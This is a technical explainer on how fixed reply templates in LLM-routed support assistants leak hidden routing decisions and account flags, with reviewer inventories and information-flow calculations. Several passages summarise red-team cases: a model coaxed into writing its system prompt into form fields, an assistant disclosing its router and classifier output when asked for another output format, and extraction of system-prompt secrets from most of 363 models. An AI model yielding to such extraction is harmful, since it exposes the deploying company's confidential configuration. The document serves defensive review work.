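# Side-channel leakage from response templates in LLM-based applications

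## How a hidden decision shapes a visible reply

Template leakage occurs when an application's choice among fixed replies unintentionally reveals information. Some applications use a language model or a smaller classifier to sort requests into categories, then answer each category with a prewritten sentence. The sorting is hidden, but if each category has its own sentence, anyone who reads the reply can infer the category, and sometimes the private data behind the decision.

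Customer support is the simplest example. A company's assistant receives a message, decides which team should handle it and sends an acknowledgement. The branch that the application takes is the route, and the component that picks it is the router. A route can also lead to a tool, a more capable model, a refusal, or a queue for human review. Developers often send cases that a model is unsure about to human review, as Snowflake's *Measure, Don't Guess* explains.

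### The path of one request

Take a support assistant with four routes and one reply for each.

| Route | Reply the customer sees |
|---|---|
| Billing | "Our billing team will reply within one working day." |
| Technical | "A technician will reply within four hours." |
| Delivery | "We are checking with the carrier." |
| Fraud review | "We need a little more time to look at your request." |

Each reply is a response template, which is a piece of fixed text. In other applications, templates may also have slots for a name or a date. Only fraud review produces the last reply, even though its text doesn't mention fraud.

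When a customer asks where a parcel is, the application usually adds data from its own records before passing the message to the router. The customer never sees this hidden state. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* describes a typical bundle as a customer's card transactions, basic account information and latest message. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a banking example in which a customer asks to send $25,000 to a new recipient, and the application adds the account history, recipient details, recent transactions and fraud signals.

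The router reads the message and the records together and returns a structured output, a short machine-readable result such as a JSON object with one field for the route. Ordinary code then reads the route, puts the ticket in the matching queue, looks up the template and sends it.

In the parcel case, the records contain a risk flag, which the payments team set after two disputed charges. The router picks fraud review, and the customer reads that the company needs a little more time. Without the flag, the same question would have produced the reply about the carrier, so the difference between the two replies comes only from the flag.

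### Jev and other typed decision models

Any language model that can fill in a JSON field can serve as the router. Since September 2026, developers have also had a more specialised tool, the typed decision model. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines it as a model that takes a state and one or more questions, each with a finite list of options that the caller supplies with the request. It returns a probability for every option and writes no free text.

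The best-known model of this kind is Jev, which the San Francisco company TypeSafe AI released in early access on 15 September 2026. The company's documentation, *Introduction*, lists three kinds of question. Choice picks one option from a list, Score rates the state against a rubric, and Noul returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether a statement is true. Choice and Score also return the probabilities behind the answer and a confidence value. As Wang and colleagues point out, this value measures how concentrated the probabilities are and does not guarantee that the answer is right. According to Tang and Zheng, TypeSafe AI has released neither Jev's architecture nor its training data.

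Ticket routing is a Choice question. In Wang and colleagues' example, the state is a complaint that an app crashes on startup, the question is "Which team should handle this ticket?", and the options are billing, technical and delivery. Jev returns "technical", with probabilities of 0.03 for billing, 0.95 for technical and 0.02 for delivery. The four-route assistant needs only a fourth option and the account records sent with the message.

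Ling, Xue and Ye (2026), in *Jev in the Wild*, counted 2,170 public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that used Jev by 22 September, a week after its release, and 81.0% of them used Choice questions. In a common arrangement they describe, the application prepares the state and defines the decision, Jev returns a result, and the application uses that result to control its next operation. Their figures cover what Jev decides in these projects but not how the projects word their replies, so they can't be used to estimate how common fixed templates are. The count also excludes private and commercial systems, where most customer support happens.

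Rivals followed within weeks. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) reported on a Microsoft model built for tasks including routing and classification. OpenAI made its Decisions API generally available on 22 October, according to *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (Mynavi News, 2026). In the week before that launch, the two most requested decision models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, were still Jev models.

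*Decision Models* (Zhang and Qi, 2026) notes that specialised and general-purpose models can offer the same typed interface, and reports results for eleven configurations of the two sorts on the same 1,000 cases. On classification and routing, Jev 1.14.0 was right 98.1% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with medium reasoning, 99.4%. These were public text-classification tasks with no private account records. Higher accuracy may increase leakage, because a router that seldom errs sends each kind of case its proper reply with few exceptions, which makes the reply a dependable guide to what the router saw. Template leakage is not a defect of Jev or of any of these products.

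### Why developers answer with fixed text

A typed decision model returns a label, so the application must produce the text of the reply separately. It can pass the label to a second model that writes the reply, or use the label to look up a sentence in a table.

Using a template is much faster than generating a reply. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare bets you're overpaying an LLM to read your invoices* (2026) reports a test in which Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, processed a customer's claim for a damaged product. One specialised model extracted the facts in 0.46 seconds and another chose between refund and repair in 0.22 seconds. A general language model then wrote the reply, which took 18.6 of the total 19.3 seconds. A template would have given the customer an answer in under a second. Generating text word by word is slow everywhere, but the exact ratio will not carry over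 to other systems because Cloudflare tested its own products on a single workflow.

Control over the content probably matters more to most companies. A manager or a lawyer can approve four fixed sentences that make promises such as "within four hours", but nobody can approve in advance everything a model might write. HackerNoon's *When Bad AI Architecture Becomes a Security Incident* describes a player who had lost access to a two-factor authentication app and wrote to Obsidian Entertainment, a video game company. The automated support reply directed the player to send account credentials and identity documents to an address at Obsidian, an unrelated maker of note-taking software. The article relies on a screenshot, so its account of how the support system worked is inference. Even so, it offers a sound remedy, which is to keep the valid contact addresses in a fixed list that the model cannot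 alter.

The same caution leads developers to keep firm rules in code. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes a refund example in which Jev estimates only whether the customer is asking for a refund, and application code checks eligibility and applies the refund limit. This is good engineering, and it also makes the visible reply easier to interpret. When an application has four templates, the wording varies only with the decision, whereas a model that writes each reply afresh varies its wording for many reasons, most of them trivial.

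### A side channel, and how it differs from disclosure

A side channel is an observable effect of a system's work that reveals information about a secret, though the designers did not intend it to. The classic examples are physical, such as the time a chip takes over a calculation or the power it draws. In template leakage, the observable effect is the choice of sentence. The company intends "We need a little more time to look at your request" to mean "please wait", but the sentence also reveals that the request has gone to fraud review.

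Direct disclosure is a simpler fault, in which the application exposes the structured output itself. Commonly, the server sends the whole JSON object to the customer's browser, and the page displays only the reply. Anyone who opens the browser's developer tools can then read the route and any probabilities the developer left in.

The two faults need different repairs. Deleting the extra fields stops the direct disclosure but not the side channel, because the template still identifies the route. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction between two kinds of attacker. One sees the probabilities, through the user interface or the API response. The other has label-only access and learns which option the model chose by watching what the application does next. They warn that hiding the probabilities removes only one source of information, and in their experiments they recovered private attributes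 from Jev's chosen routes alone.

Security engineers knew of this problem long before language models. If a login page answers some failed attempts with "unknown user name" and others with "wrong password", a stranger can try a list of email addresses and find out which have accounts. MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws, the Common Weakness Enumeration, lists this as CWE-204, observable response discrepancy. The usual fix is to show the same message for both failures.

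In 2002 the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay showed how much an attacker can learn from a single distinguishable error. Many systems at the time encrypted messages in fixed-size blocks and filled the last block with padding bytes that followed a set pattern. A server would decrypt an incoming message, check the padding and return a recognisable error if the pattern was wrong. In Vaudenay's attack, someone who has intercepted an encrypted block but has no key puts a block of freely chosen bytes in front of it, sends both to the server and watches for the error.

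In the encryption mode that these systems used, changing a byte of the front block predictably changes the matching byte of the decrypted text. The attacker therefore tries up to 256 values for the last byte, about 128 on average, until the padding error disappears. If *r* is the value that works and *c* is the byte in the same position of the genuine preceding block, the secret byte is *r* ⊕ *c* ⊕ 1, where ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or and 1 is the value of a correct one-byte padding. (Occasionally a longer padding pattern turns up by accident, and one more query rules it out.) The attacker then repeats the process for each earlier byte in the block. With enough of these yes-or-no replies from the "padding oracle", the attacker can recover the whole text.

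### What the reply gives away, and to whom

To infer the route from a reply, an observer must know which sentence belongs to which route. This is seldom hard to learn because templates repeat word for word, so a handful of conversations or a few screenshots posted by customers in a forum are enough. The observer may be passive, seeing replies or their traces without writing the requests, or an active user who writes requests to learn from the replies, as Vaudenay's attacker did. The harm depends on what information the application used to choose the route.

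When an application routes a request by its topic, the customer learns nothing from which reply she gets. If she reports a double charge and receives the billing reply, she already knows she wrote about billing. But a partner who shares the account, or a colleague who glances at a notification on her phone, can learn this from the reply without seeing the question. This is trivial for most companies, but it would not be for a clinic whose assistant has a separate route for pregnancy. Anyone with access to stored messages learns the topic from the reply only if the log leaves out the customer's own words.

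Someone watching the network can usually learn less, because encryption hides the text of the reply, but it tends to leave the approximate length visible. The delivery reply has 33 characters and the technical reply has 42, which may be enough to tell them apart. The billing and fraud review replies both have 51, so length alone would not distinguish them.

**The route reveals a business rule.** Suppose the assistant sends every refund request above a certain amount to fraud review, and the company keeps that threshold secret. An active user who can vary the amount can find the threshold by halving the range with each request. Ten requests are enough to locate a threshold between $1 and $1,000 to the exact dollar, provided that the rule is a clean cut-off and the requests don't arouse suspicion. A log reader who sees many requests next to their replies can find the same threshold without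 sending anything. A person looking over the customer's shoulder, or watching encrypted traffic, will rarely see enough to find it.

The company bears most of the loss here. There is no loss if the rule is already in the published terms, but the loss is serious if thieves can use the rule to stay just below the limit.

**The route depends on hidden state.** This happens in the parcel case, and it deserves most of a reviewer's attention. The customer asked about a delivery, and nothing in her message explains the fraud review reply, so she can conclude that something in the company's records does. If she is honest, she learns that the company suspects her, or at least her account. If the person writing is a thief who has taken over the account, the thief can take the reply as a warning to hurry. The harmless-looking reply, "We are checking with the carrier", also helps the thief because it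 suggests that no flag is blocking them yet.

What a template reveals depends on the request that led to it. When a customer reports a stolen card and the assistant answers with the fraud review template, the choice of template reveals only what she already said. A reviewer who checks each template without considering which requests can lead to it will miss this.

People other than the customer can learn more from this kind of route than from the first two. A spouse or employer who shares the account may notice that it is under suspicion when the account holder has not. People who read the logs can learn the most. A company may restrict risk flags to its payments team but still pass chat transcripts to support agents, outside contractors and an analytics supplier. Any of them can search the transcripts for one sentence and get a list of the customers whose requests went to fraud review.

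## Listing every reply and what distinguishes it

Searching the transcripts for one sentence works because only one route sends it. To find every such sentence in an application, a reviewer draws up an inventory, a table listing each route, the exact text it sends, and whether any other route can send the same text.

### Finding every route

The list starts with the options in the router's question, but those are seldom all of it. As Wang and colleagues note, an application applies its own rules to the model's output before acting on it, and those rules can add routes. A common rule sends the request to a person when no option is probable enough. Ling and colleagues describe another in pi-jev, a project that uses Jev to check an AI agent's commands before they run. The program compares Jev's risk ratings with set thresholds, and its settings determine whether the user must confirm the command.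 This confirmation request is a visible reply, so it belongs in the list even though no option in the question is labelled "ask the user".

Some messages fit more than one option. *Routing Agents with Jev and Laya* (Dubois, 2026) describes a car-rental assistant that sends each request to one of four specialist agents, then checks the specialist's answer with a yes/no question. The follow-up, *Routing with Jev, Laya and LangChain4j Agentic, part 2* (Dubois, 2026), reports that this design handled ambiguous requests badly and changes it so that several specialists can work on one request. If any combination of the four can respond, there are 15 possibilities instead of 4, and each may affect the reply in its own way. The application also needs a route for answers that fail the yes/no check, perhaps a second attempt or a stock apology.

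Failures add more routes. The router may time out or return a label that the code doesn't recognise, and the customer will see something in either case. The model's supplier can also refuse a request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, several Claude models include safety classifiers that can decline a request, and the refusal arrives as a normal response with a special stop reason, so code that checks only for errors will miss it. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* explains that the developer has to write the message the customer reads. A refusal can also interrupt a reply that is already partly on the screen, so cut-off replies belong on the list too.

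Refusals matter for privacy because hidden data can cause them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the safety checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and material from connected services, so text the user never typed can trigger them. The article is about Claude's own apps, which notify the user when a check switches the conversation to another model. A support assistant that adds account notes to each message could also refuse because of those notes, without telling the user that a check was triggered.

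Chatting with the assistant and recording its replies is a poor substitute for reading the code. If one request in a thousand takes a particular route, a hundred test messages will miss that route about 90% of the time. The router may also be inconsistent, so one conversation doesn't prove that a message always gets the same reply. Tang and Zheng cite an independent test in which Jev changed 4 of 510 labels when the testers repeated identical requests.

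It is better to trace the code in both directions. The reviewer follows each option, threshold and error handler forwards to the text it sends, then finds every place where the application sends text to a customer and works backwards to the conditions that lead there. A text that turns up only on the backward pass usually belongs to a route missing from the list. Some templates are stored outside the code, in translation files or a help-desk product, and support staff who take over a conversation often have their own saved replies. These belong on the list too.

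### The finished inventory

For the support assistant, the search turns up eight routes. The router chooses among the first four, and the surrounding code adds the rest.

| Route | What leads to it | Exact text | What comes with it | Unique text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Router picks billing | "Our billing team will reply within one working day." | Link to invoices | Yes |
| Technical | Router picks technical | "A technician will reply within four hours." | Link to service status | Yes |
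| Delivery | Router picks delivery | "We are checking with the carrier." | Tracking link | Yes |
| Fraud review | Router picks fraud review | "We need a little more time to look at your request." | Refund button disappears | Yes |
| Human handover | No option reaches a probability of 0.6 | "A colleague will join this chat shortly." | Chat stays open | Yes |
| Fallback | Router returns an unknown label | "Something went wrong. Please try again." | Nothing | No, same as timeout |
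| Timeout | Router takes longer than five seconds | "Something went wrong. Please try again." | Nothing | No, same as fallback |
| Refusal | Provider's safety classifier objects to the message or the account notes | "We can't help with this request." | Message box closes | Yes |

Six of the eight routes have a unique reply, so anyone who knows the table can identify those routes from the reply alone. The fallback and timeout routes send the same sentence, so the customer can tell from the text only that something failed, although the five-second wait may still reveal the timeout.

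The reviewer should also mark the routes that depend on hidden state, because a unique text is not a fault in itself. The parcel case showed that fraud review and delivery both do. Human handover can too, though this is easier to overlook. A risk flag might split the router's probabilities between delivery and fraud review so that neither reaches 0.6, in which case the offer of a colleague is also a sign of the flag.

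### What can differ between two replies

Differences between whole sentences are easy to spot, but smaller ones often remain after an attempt to remove them. For example, the company might replace its four main templates with "Thank you, we have received your message" but let each team add what it needs.

The fraud team adds an optional clause, "and may contact you for more details". No other team uses it, so the clause identifies the route as surely as the old sentence did. The billing team still promises a waiting time of one working day, and the technical team promises four hours. The fraud team promises no time, and customers who are used to seeing one will notice its absence just as easily.

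An empty slot can distinguish a reply, just as a filled one can. If the greeting includes the customer's first name but the fraud queue doesn't load the customer's profile, the reply begins "Hello ," with no name. A missing translation can also distinguish a reply. A customer who has been writing in Spanish and gets a reply in English may have reached the one template that nobody translated.

Other differences are hard to see on the screen. Two replies may both end with "Read more" but link to different help pages, one of them about disputed payments. One template may have a curly apostrophe and another a straight one because different people typed them in different programs. A short script will detect this difference, though a reader will probably miss it. The reviewer should therefore fill in every slot as a customer would see it and compare the texts character by character, including the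 link addresses.

A follow-up question often reveals more about the user's request than the acknowledgement before it. Very few requests would lead to "Which of these payments do you recognise?", although a generic question such as "What is your order number?" could follow almost any request.

The reply may also come with an action, such as removing the refund button, changing the order status to "on hold", or sending a second email. These changes may appear outside the chat window, where a reviewer who reads only the chat will not see them. If two routes send the same words but only one removes the button, users can still tell them apart, and the inventory should record the difference. Replies can also differ in length and timing, so reviewers need to take measurements as well as read the templates.

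### When a model writes the reply

Some applications have a language model write each reply from scratch. The replies then contain no fixed sentence, but they may still follow a pattern, because each route often has its own prompt. The prompt for fraud review might instruct the model to begin by thanking the customer for their patience, give no dates, and close by asking them not to open a second ticket. The middle of the reply will vary from one customer to the next, but the wording of the opening and closing will be nearly identical every time.

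A prompt's prohibitions can also reveal the route. If only the fraud review prompt forbids mentioning a date, and replies from every other route include one, a run of replies without a date points to fraud review. An observer may need several replies to be sure, whereas one would have been enough with a template. Switching to a different model on one route can also change the tone, even if the prompts are identical.

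For routes where a model writes the reply, the inventory should record the model, the prescribed phrases and the forbidden subjects instead of exact text. The reviewer can then generate a few dozen replies per route and look for wording that appears in only one of them. A statistical test is needed to determine whether an observer could reliably tell the routes apart.

### Checking that the structured output is hidden

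The work on wording is wasted if the application also sends the label. To check, the reviewer opens the browser's developer tools, triggers each route once, saves everything the browser sends or receives, and searches it for route names, queue names, model names and probabilities.

ChatGPT had a fault of this kind in September 2025. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges and found telemetry fields that recorded an automatic switch, including one that named the model that had answered, "gpt-5-chat-safety". The Decoder reported that the interface did not notify users of the switch. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that the company was testing safety routing message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Lex's conclusions about which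 subjects trigger the switch are much less certain than the existence of the fields, because they rest on one user's conversations.

The page source is the first place to look, because it may contain a hidden form field or a style name such as "ticket-fraud". Sometimes the page's script includes the whole table of routes and templates so the browser can look up the text itself. A stranger can then read the company's inventory without sending a message.

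API responses need the same search, especially when the application forwards a model provider's response unchanged. Anthropic's refusals include a category field that names the policy area. In a sample from AWS, the category is "cyber" and a stock explanation mentions restrictions on cyber content. According to Anthropic, other fields show whether a fallback model wrote the answer. The application needs this information in its own code but not in the customer's browser.

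Streaming, in which the server sends a reply piece by piece, is easier to get wrong. LangChain's *Streaming* documents the streaming modes in LangGraph, a framework for applications that run in several steps. One mode sends the application's full state after every step. Another sends the name of each step and what it changed. A third sends the text of every model call, including calls the developer did not set up to stream. If the router is one of those calls and the server forwards the stream to the browser, the browser receives the router's structured output along with the reply.

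LangGraph has a "nostream" tag for keeping internal output out of that third mode, but the reviewer should still test the result. In *Trouble Disabling Streamed Chunks*, a developer on LangChain's forum reports trying the tag and two other settings without success. Internal messages appeared in the chat for a second and then vanished, so a reviewer who checked only the finished page would miss them. In another thread, *LLM invoked in Tool streams to Main Chat Panel*, text from a model inside a tool kept appearing in the main chat. Either developer may have made a configuration mistake, but a customer would still see the same output.

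Headers are short lines of technical information that accompany a web response. *VSR Decision Tracking Headers* describes three headers that vLLM Semantic Router, an open-source routing program, adds automatically to help with debugging. They show the category of the request, the model chosen and whether the model used extra reasoning. The program omits them when the answer comes from its cache or an error occurs, so their absence also distinguishes some responses from others. vLLM (2026) announced that version 0.1 also puts the results of its check for made-up facts in headers, so that other systems can act on them. The public-facing server should remove all such headers before a response leaves the company.

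URLs, ticket numbers and analytics calls are the last places to check. The application may redirect a customer to an address that contains "fraud-review", or give her a ticket number that starts with FR. Analytics code often reports an event named after the route, which exposes the label in the browser and sends it to an outside company.

### When the model itself passes on hidden text

In two security tests, the model put hidden material where the user could read it. The search for labels assumes instead that the application's code exposes them.

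Praetorian's *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives* describes an administrative assistant that could answer only with fixed templates. It sorted each message into a known type of task, filled in the matching form and sent a canned reply. Anything it couldn't match got a generic help message. The developers probably meant this design to keep the model from disclosing anything, and the chat replies did stay fixed. But the model also generated the contents of the form fields, and the testers got it to write its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) there. The same weakness affected every type of task that filled in a form.

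The testers in this case read the hidden text itself, which is direct disclosure. The inventory therefore also includes every field, file or log entry that the model can write to and a user can read. It could also have a column for what each field should accept, since Praetorian recommends that an email field accept only valid email addresses.

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) reports a test that the security company Quarkslab ran on a customer's support assistant before its release. The assistant refused every direct question about itself, and the first 129 attempts failed. When the testers asked for answers in a different output format, the assistant disclosed its router and agents, its tool calls, the output of its safety classifier and internal procedures for support staff. It did not disclose its system prompt. An identifier in its answers had already revealed which framework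 the developers used.

El Yadini demonstrates the fault on a mock health insurer's assistant, whose server returns whatever the model writes. The mock is simpler than the real assistant, so it shows how the disclosure works but not how often it would succeed. This too is direct disclosure, because the structured output appeared in the reply. Recording an exact text is therefore not enough for a route on which a model writes freely. The reviewer must also list everything the model can see on that route, including earlier router results, and check whether any code filters the reply before sending it. El Yadini considers such a filter the only lasting fix, since an instruction to refuse certain questions does not control what the answer contains.

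### A refusal is also a reply

In the Nevan study, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tested 363 models by putting a random 16-character code in the system prompt with an order to protect it. They got 296 of the models to print the code, which is again direct disclosure. A small experiment in the appendix is closer to template leakage because the secret affected only whether the model refused.

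The researchers asked three models to repeat lists of random three-character strings, 20 times under each condition. When the list contained no part of the code, none of the models refused. When it included the code's first three characters, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused 10 times out of 20, Xiaomi's MiMo v2.6 Pro refused 8 times, and Gemini 3.8 Flash never refused. When the researchers changed the capital letter in that fragment to lower case, DeepSeek never refused and MiMo refused 3 times.

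For the two models that reacted, a refusal was therefore good evidence that the list contained part of the secret. Compliance was much weaker evidence that it didn't, because MiMo complied in 12 of 20 trials when the list contained the fragment. DeepSeek never explained its refusals, so the only signal was the refusal itself. Serpa and colleagues present this as an observed case, not a systematic study. Twenty trials without a refusal are also compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about one in seven.

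MiMo sometimes repeated the whole list and added a disclaimer, sometimes left out the matching string, and sometimes refused outright. The inventory therefore needs separate rows for a full refusal, a partial answer and an answer with a warning, each with a note of any hidden data that can cause it. In the support assistant, account notes can cause a refusal, so answering a question about a parcel with "We can't help with this request" would point to the customer's file, just as the fraud review reply does.

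## Calculating how much a reply reveals

The inventory shows which replies differ, but not how much anyone can learn from the difference. To calculate that, a reviewer needs to know how common each value of the secret is and how often each value leads to each reply.

### The channel table

A channel table has one row for each value of the secret and one column for each visible reply. The same sentence with and without a refund button counts as two replies, so it needs two columns. Each cell gives the probability that the value in that row produces the reply in that column, so every row adds up to 1. The table comes from quantitative information flow, the study of how much a program's output reveals about its secret input.

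This calculation treats the route as the secret and excludes the extra routes that the surrounding code adds. If the assistant has four distinct texts, the table is simple.

| Route | Share of requests | Billing text | Technical text | Delivery text | Fraud review text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Technical | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivery | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
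| Fraud review | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If fraud review sends the billing text instead, the 1 in the bottom row moves to the billing column and the last column disappears.

In a real application the reviewer has to estimate the cells from test runs, and *F-BLEAU* (2019) gives a method for doing this when the system's inner workings are unknown. The calculations below assume that the observer knows both the shares and the table. A real observer may know less and do worse.

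### What each measure answers

Best-guess accuracy answers the plainest question, which is how often an observer who always picks the likeliest answer is right. Before any reply arrives, the best guess is billing, and it is right half the time. To get the accuracy after the reply, multiply each cell by the share of its row, take the largest product in each column and add these up:

accuracy after = Σ*y* max*s* P(*s*) × P(*y* | *s*)

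where *s* is a value of the secret and *y* is a reply. With four distinct texts this gives 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 1. With the shared text, the billing column contains 0.50 for billing and 0.05 for fraud review. The observer guesses billing every time, and the total is 0.95.

Geoffrey Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) converts this accuracy into a measure in bits called min-entropy leakage. It is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the observer's accuracy after the reply to the accuracy before it, so one bit means that the reply doubles the observer's chance of being right. The distinct texts leak log₂(1 / 0.50) = 1 bit and the shared text leaks log₂(0.95 / 0.50) = 0.93 bits. Under this formula, a set of *n* possible replies can multiply the accuracy by at most *n*. The inventory had seven different texts, so if nothing else about the replies differs,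 one reply can leak at most log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits.

Mutual information measures how much the reply reduces the observer's uncertainty on average:

I = Σ*s,y* P(*s*) × P(*y* | *s*) × log₂( P(*y* | *s*) / P(*y*) )

The information a reply reveals, in bits, is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it saves an observer. Without the reply, an observer who asked "Is it billing?", then "Is it technical?", then "Is it delivery?" would need 1.7 questions on average. The theoretical minimum is 1.65 bits, and a reply reveals all of it if the four texts are distinct. With the shared text, it reveals only 1.41 bits.

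The two kinds of bits are not interchangeable. Four distinct texts reveal the route completely, but the leakage is 1 bit on one scale and 1.65 bits on the other.

The measures can also rank two systems in opposite orders, which was Smith's main objection to mutual information. In one version of his example, two programs each receive a secret number from 0 to 65,535, with every number equally likely. Program A prints the whole number if it is divisible by eight and otherwise prints 1. Program B always prints the last three binary digits. Mutual information is higher for B, at 3 bits compared with 2.17 for A. But someone who sees A's output can guess the secret in one try about 12.5% of the time, compared with 1 time in 8,192 for B. Min-entropy leakage is higher for A, at about 13 bits compared with 3 for B.

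This measure also fails to distinguish some programs that pose different risks. A program that always prints everything except the last three digits leaks 13 bits, the same as A, although it never reveals the whole number. Smith points out that this program is worse than A if the observer gets several guesses, but that A may be worse if a wrong guess raises an alarm, since A's observer knows when not to guess.

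For the support assistant, a reviewer should also look at the individual probabilities. When fraud review shares the billing text, 9% of replies with that text are for fraud review (0.05 out of 0.55). If fraud review shared the delivery text instead, best-guess accuracy would still be 0.95, but that share would rise to 25% (0.05 out of 0.20).

### From the route to the risk flag

The route is seldom the most important secret. In the parcel case, the most important secret was the risk flag in the customer's records, and the route was only evidence of that flag.

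Suppose 10% of accounts are flagged, and flagged and unflagged customers write equally often. The router sends requests from flagged accounts to fraud review with probability 0.41, and other requests with probability 0.01. The remaining requests split among the other routes in the usual proportions. The channel table now has one row for each value of the flag.

| Account | Share of requests | Billing | Technical | Delivery | Fraud review |
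|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.10 | 0.311 | 0.186 | 0.093 | 0.410 |
| Not flagged | 0.90 | 0.521 | 0.313 | 0.156 | 0.010 |

Out of 1,000 requests, 100 come from flagged accounts, and 41 of these go to fraud review. So do 9 of the other 900. If fraud review has its own reply text, 41 of the 50 requests that receive it come from flagged accounts, so the text raises the probability of a flag from 10% to 82%. Any other text lowers it to about 6%.

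With the shared text, the 50 fraud review requests are part of a group of 550 that receive the same reply. Of the accounts in that group, 72 are flagged, including 41 from fraud review and 31 that actually went to billing. An observer who sees the reply without knowing the question can therefore raise the probability that an account is flagged only to 13%.

| Measure | Distinct text | Shared text |
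|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a flag after any reply | 82% | 13% |
| Best-guess accuracy (0.90 before the reply) | 0.932 | 0.90 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0.05 bits | 0 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.12 bits | 0.01 bits |

With the distinct text, one reply in twenty comes close to revealing to the customer that she is under suspicion. The lower three rows average that reply with the other nineteen, which makes even the distinct text look almost harmless. Those nineteen don't change the observer's guess, since guessing "no flag" for everyone was already right 90% of the time.

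In *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019) attribute this to averaging. An output that occurs very rarely barely affects an average, even if it reveals the secret completely. For a more cautious defender, they suggest taking the maximum over all outputs that can occur. The top row of the table applies this idea to the probability of a flag.

The maximum can also exaggerate leakage. Smith's example is a password checker, which reveals the whole password to anyone who guesses it. A measure based only on the worst output rates this checker no better than a program that prints the password. It therefore makes sense to report the maximum together with how often it occurs, which here is 82% in 5% of replies.

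The zero in the table is also misleading. With the shared text, "no flag" remains the best guess after every reply, so best-guess accuracy doesn't change, although the probabilities do. Whether the change in probabilities matters depends on what the observer wants. For example, a scammer who can see the replies might phone customers, posing as the fraud team. Each call to a flagged customer earns $8 on average, and each call to anyone else loses $1. Calling 100 customers at random loses $10. A scammer who sees one reply per customer and calls only those who received the shared text makes about $10 from the same 100 customers. With a distinct text, the scammer makes about $32 from five calls.

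Alvim and colleagues handle such cases with a gain function, which assigns a value to each combination of an observer's action and the true secret. Leakage is how much the reply raises the observer's expected gain. Best-guess accuracy is the special case in which a correct guess scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. A reviewer who can say how a thief, an employer or a curious colleague would use the information can calculate the harm more directly this way than with a standard measure.

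Processing an output further never adds information about the secret, a principle that Alvim and colleagues include among their axioms. In this example the reply depends on the flag only through the route, so it can't reveal more about the flag than the route does. Merging two texts is also processing of this kind. It may not reduce the leak, but it can't make it worse unless it also introduces a new difference that depends on the flag.

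### When the replies add up

A rise from 10% to 13% is small, but customers write more than once. Several replies are easiest to combine using the odds of a flag, which start at 1 to 9. A flagged account receives the shared text with probability 0.72 and an unflagged account with probability 0.53, so each shared text multiplies the odds by 0.72 / 0.53, or about 1.36. Ten shared texts in a row multiply the odds by 21, which brings the probability of a flag to about 70%.

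However, fewer than 4% of flagged customers, and about 0.2% of the others, would receive this run in their first ten replies. A more typical flagged customer gets seven shared texts and three others, and each of the three multiplies the odds of a flag by 0.60. The probability of a flag is then 17%. For the average flagged customer, it would take close to 60 replies for that probability to reach 90%.

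Sharing a text only delays the observer, though. *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics* (2024) treats it as a basic requirement that leakage approaches all the information in the secret as the number of independent observations grows.

Multiplying the odds by the same factor for each reply is correct only if the replies are independent, meaning that once we know whether the account has a flag, earlier replies don't help predict the next one. They usually do help, because people differ in what they ask. A small business with many invoices, for example, will repeatedly write about billing and get the shared text almost every time, whether or not it has a flag.

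Suppose, as an extreme case, that each customer only ever asks about one subject, with 53% asking about billing, 32% about technical problems and 16% about deliveries (rounded), and that flags are equally common in all three groups. The channel table for a single reply is the same as before, so the first shared text still raises the probability of a flag to 13%. But the probability is 11% after two shared texts and back to 10% after ten, because nearly everyone with an unbroken run of shared texts is someone who asks about billing. The observer has learned which subject the customer asks about instead of whether the customer has a flag.

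Customers' habits can also help the observer. In the same population, a customer who receives the technical text twice and then the shared text must have gone to fraud review, because she never asks about billing. The probability of a flag is then 62%. If the replies were independent, the same sequence would lower the probability of a flag to 5%.

With a distinct fraud review text, the first reply puts the probability that the customer is flagged at 82%, and a second would raise it above 99% if it were independent of the first. But an unflagged customer may have gone to fraud review for a lasting reason, such as unusually large orders, and her next request will probably go there too. Repeating the same message adds even less evidence when the router nearly always gives the same answer. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, measured how evidence accumulates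 across real users' requests and had to correct for repeated prompts, because these made the evidence look stronger than it was.

An active user can choose requests that don't overlap in what they reveal. Suppose the secret refund threshold is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 whole-dollar values from $1 to $1,000. A request in the middle of the range rules out half of the values, while a request for $2 only separates a threshold of $1 from the rest. Each request still raises best-guess accuracy from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and so leaks one bit by that measure. After ten requests, a user who halves the range each time can locate the threshold, but one who works upwards a dollar at a time can distinguish only 11 cases and has an accuracy of 1.1%. Smith makes the same comparison between binary search and password guessing, and describes it as an unsolved difficulty for his measure. A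 reviewer therefore can't calculate the total leakage by multiplying the leakage of one reply by the number of requests.

### Zero leakage

An application leaks nothing about a secret if the distribution of replies is the same for every value of the secret, given what the observer already knows. In symbols,

P(*y* | *s*, *k*) = P(*y* | *s′*, *k*)

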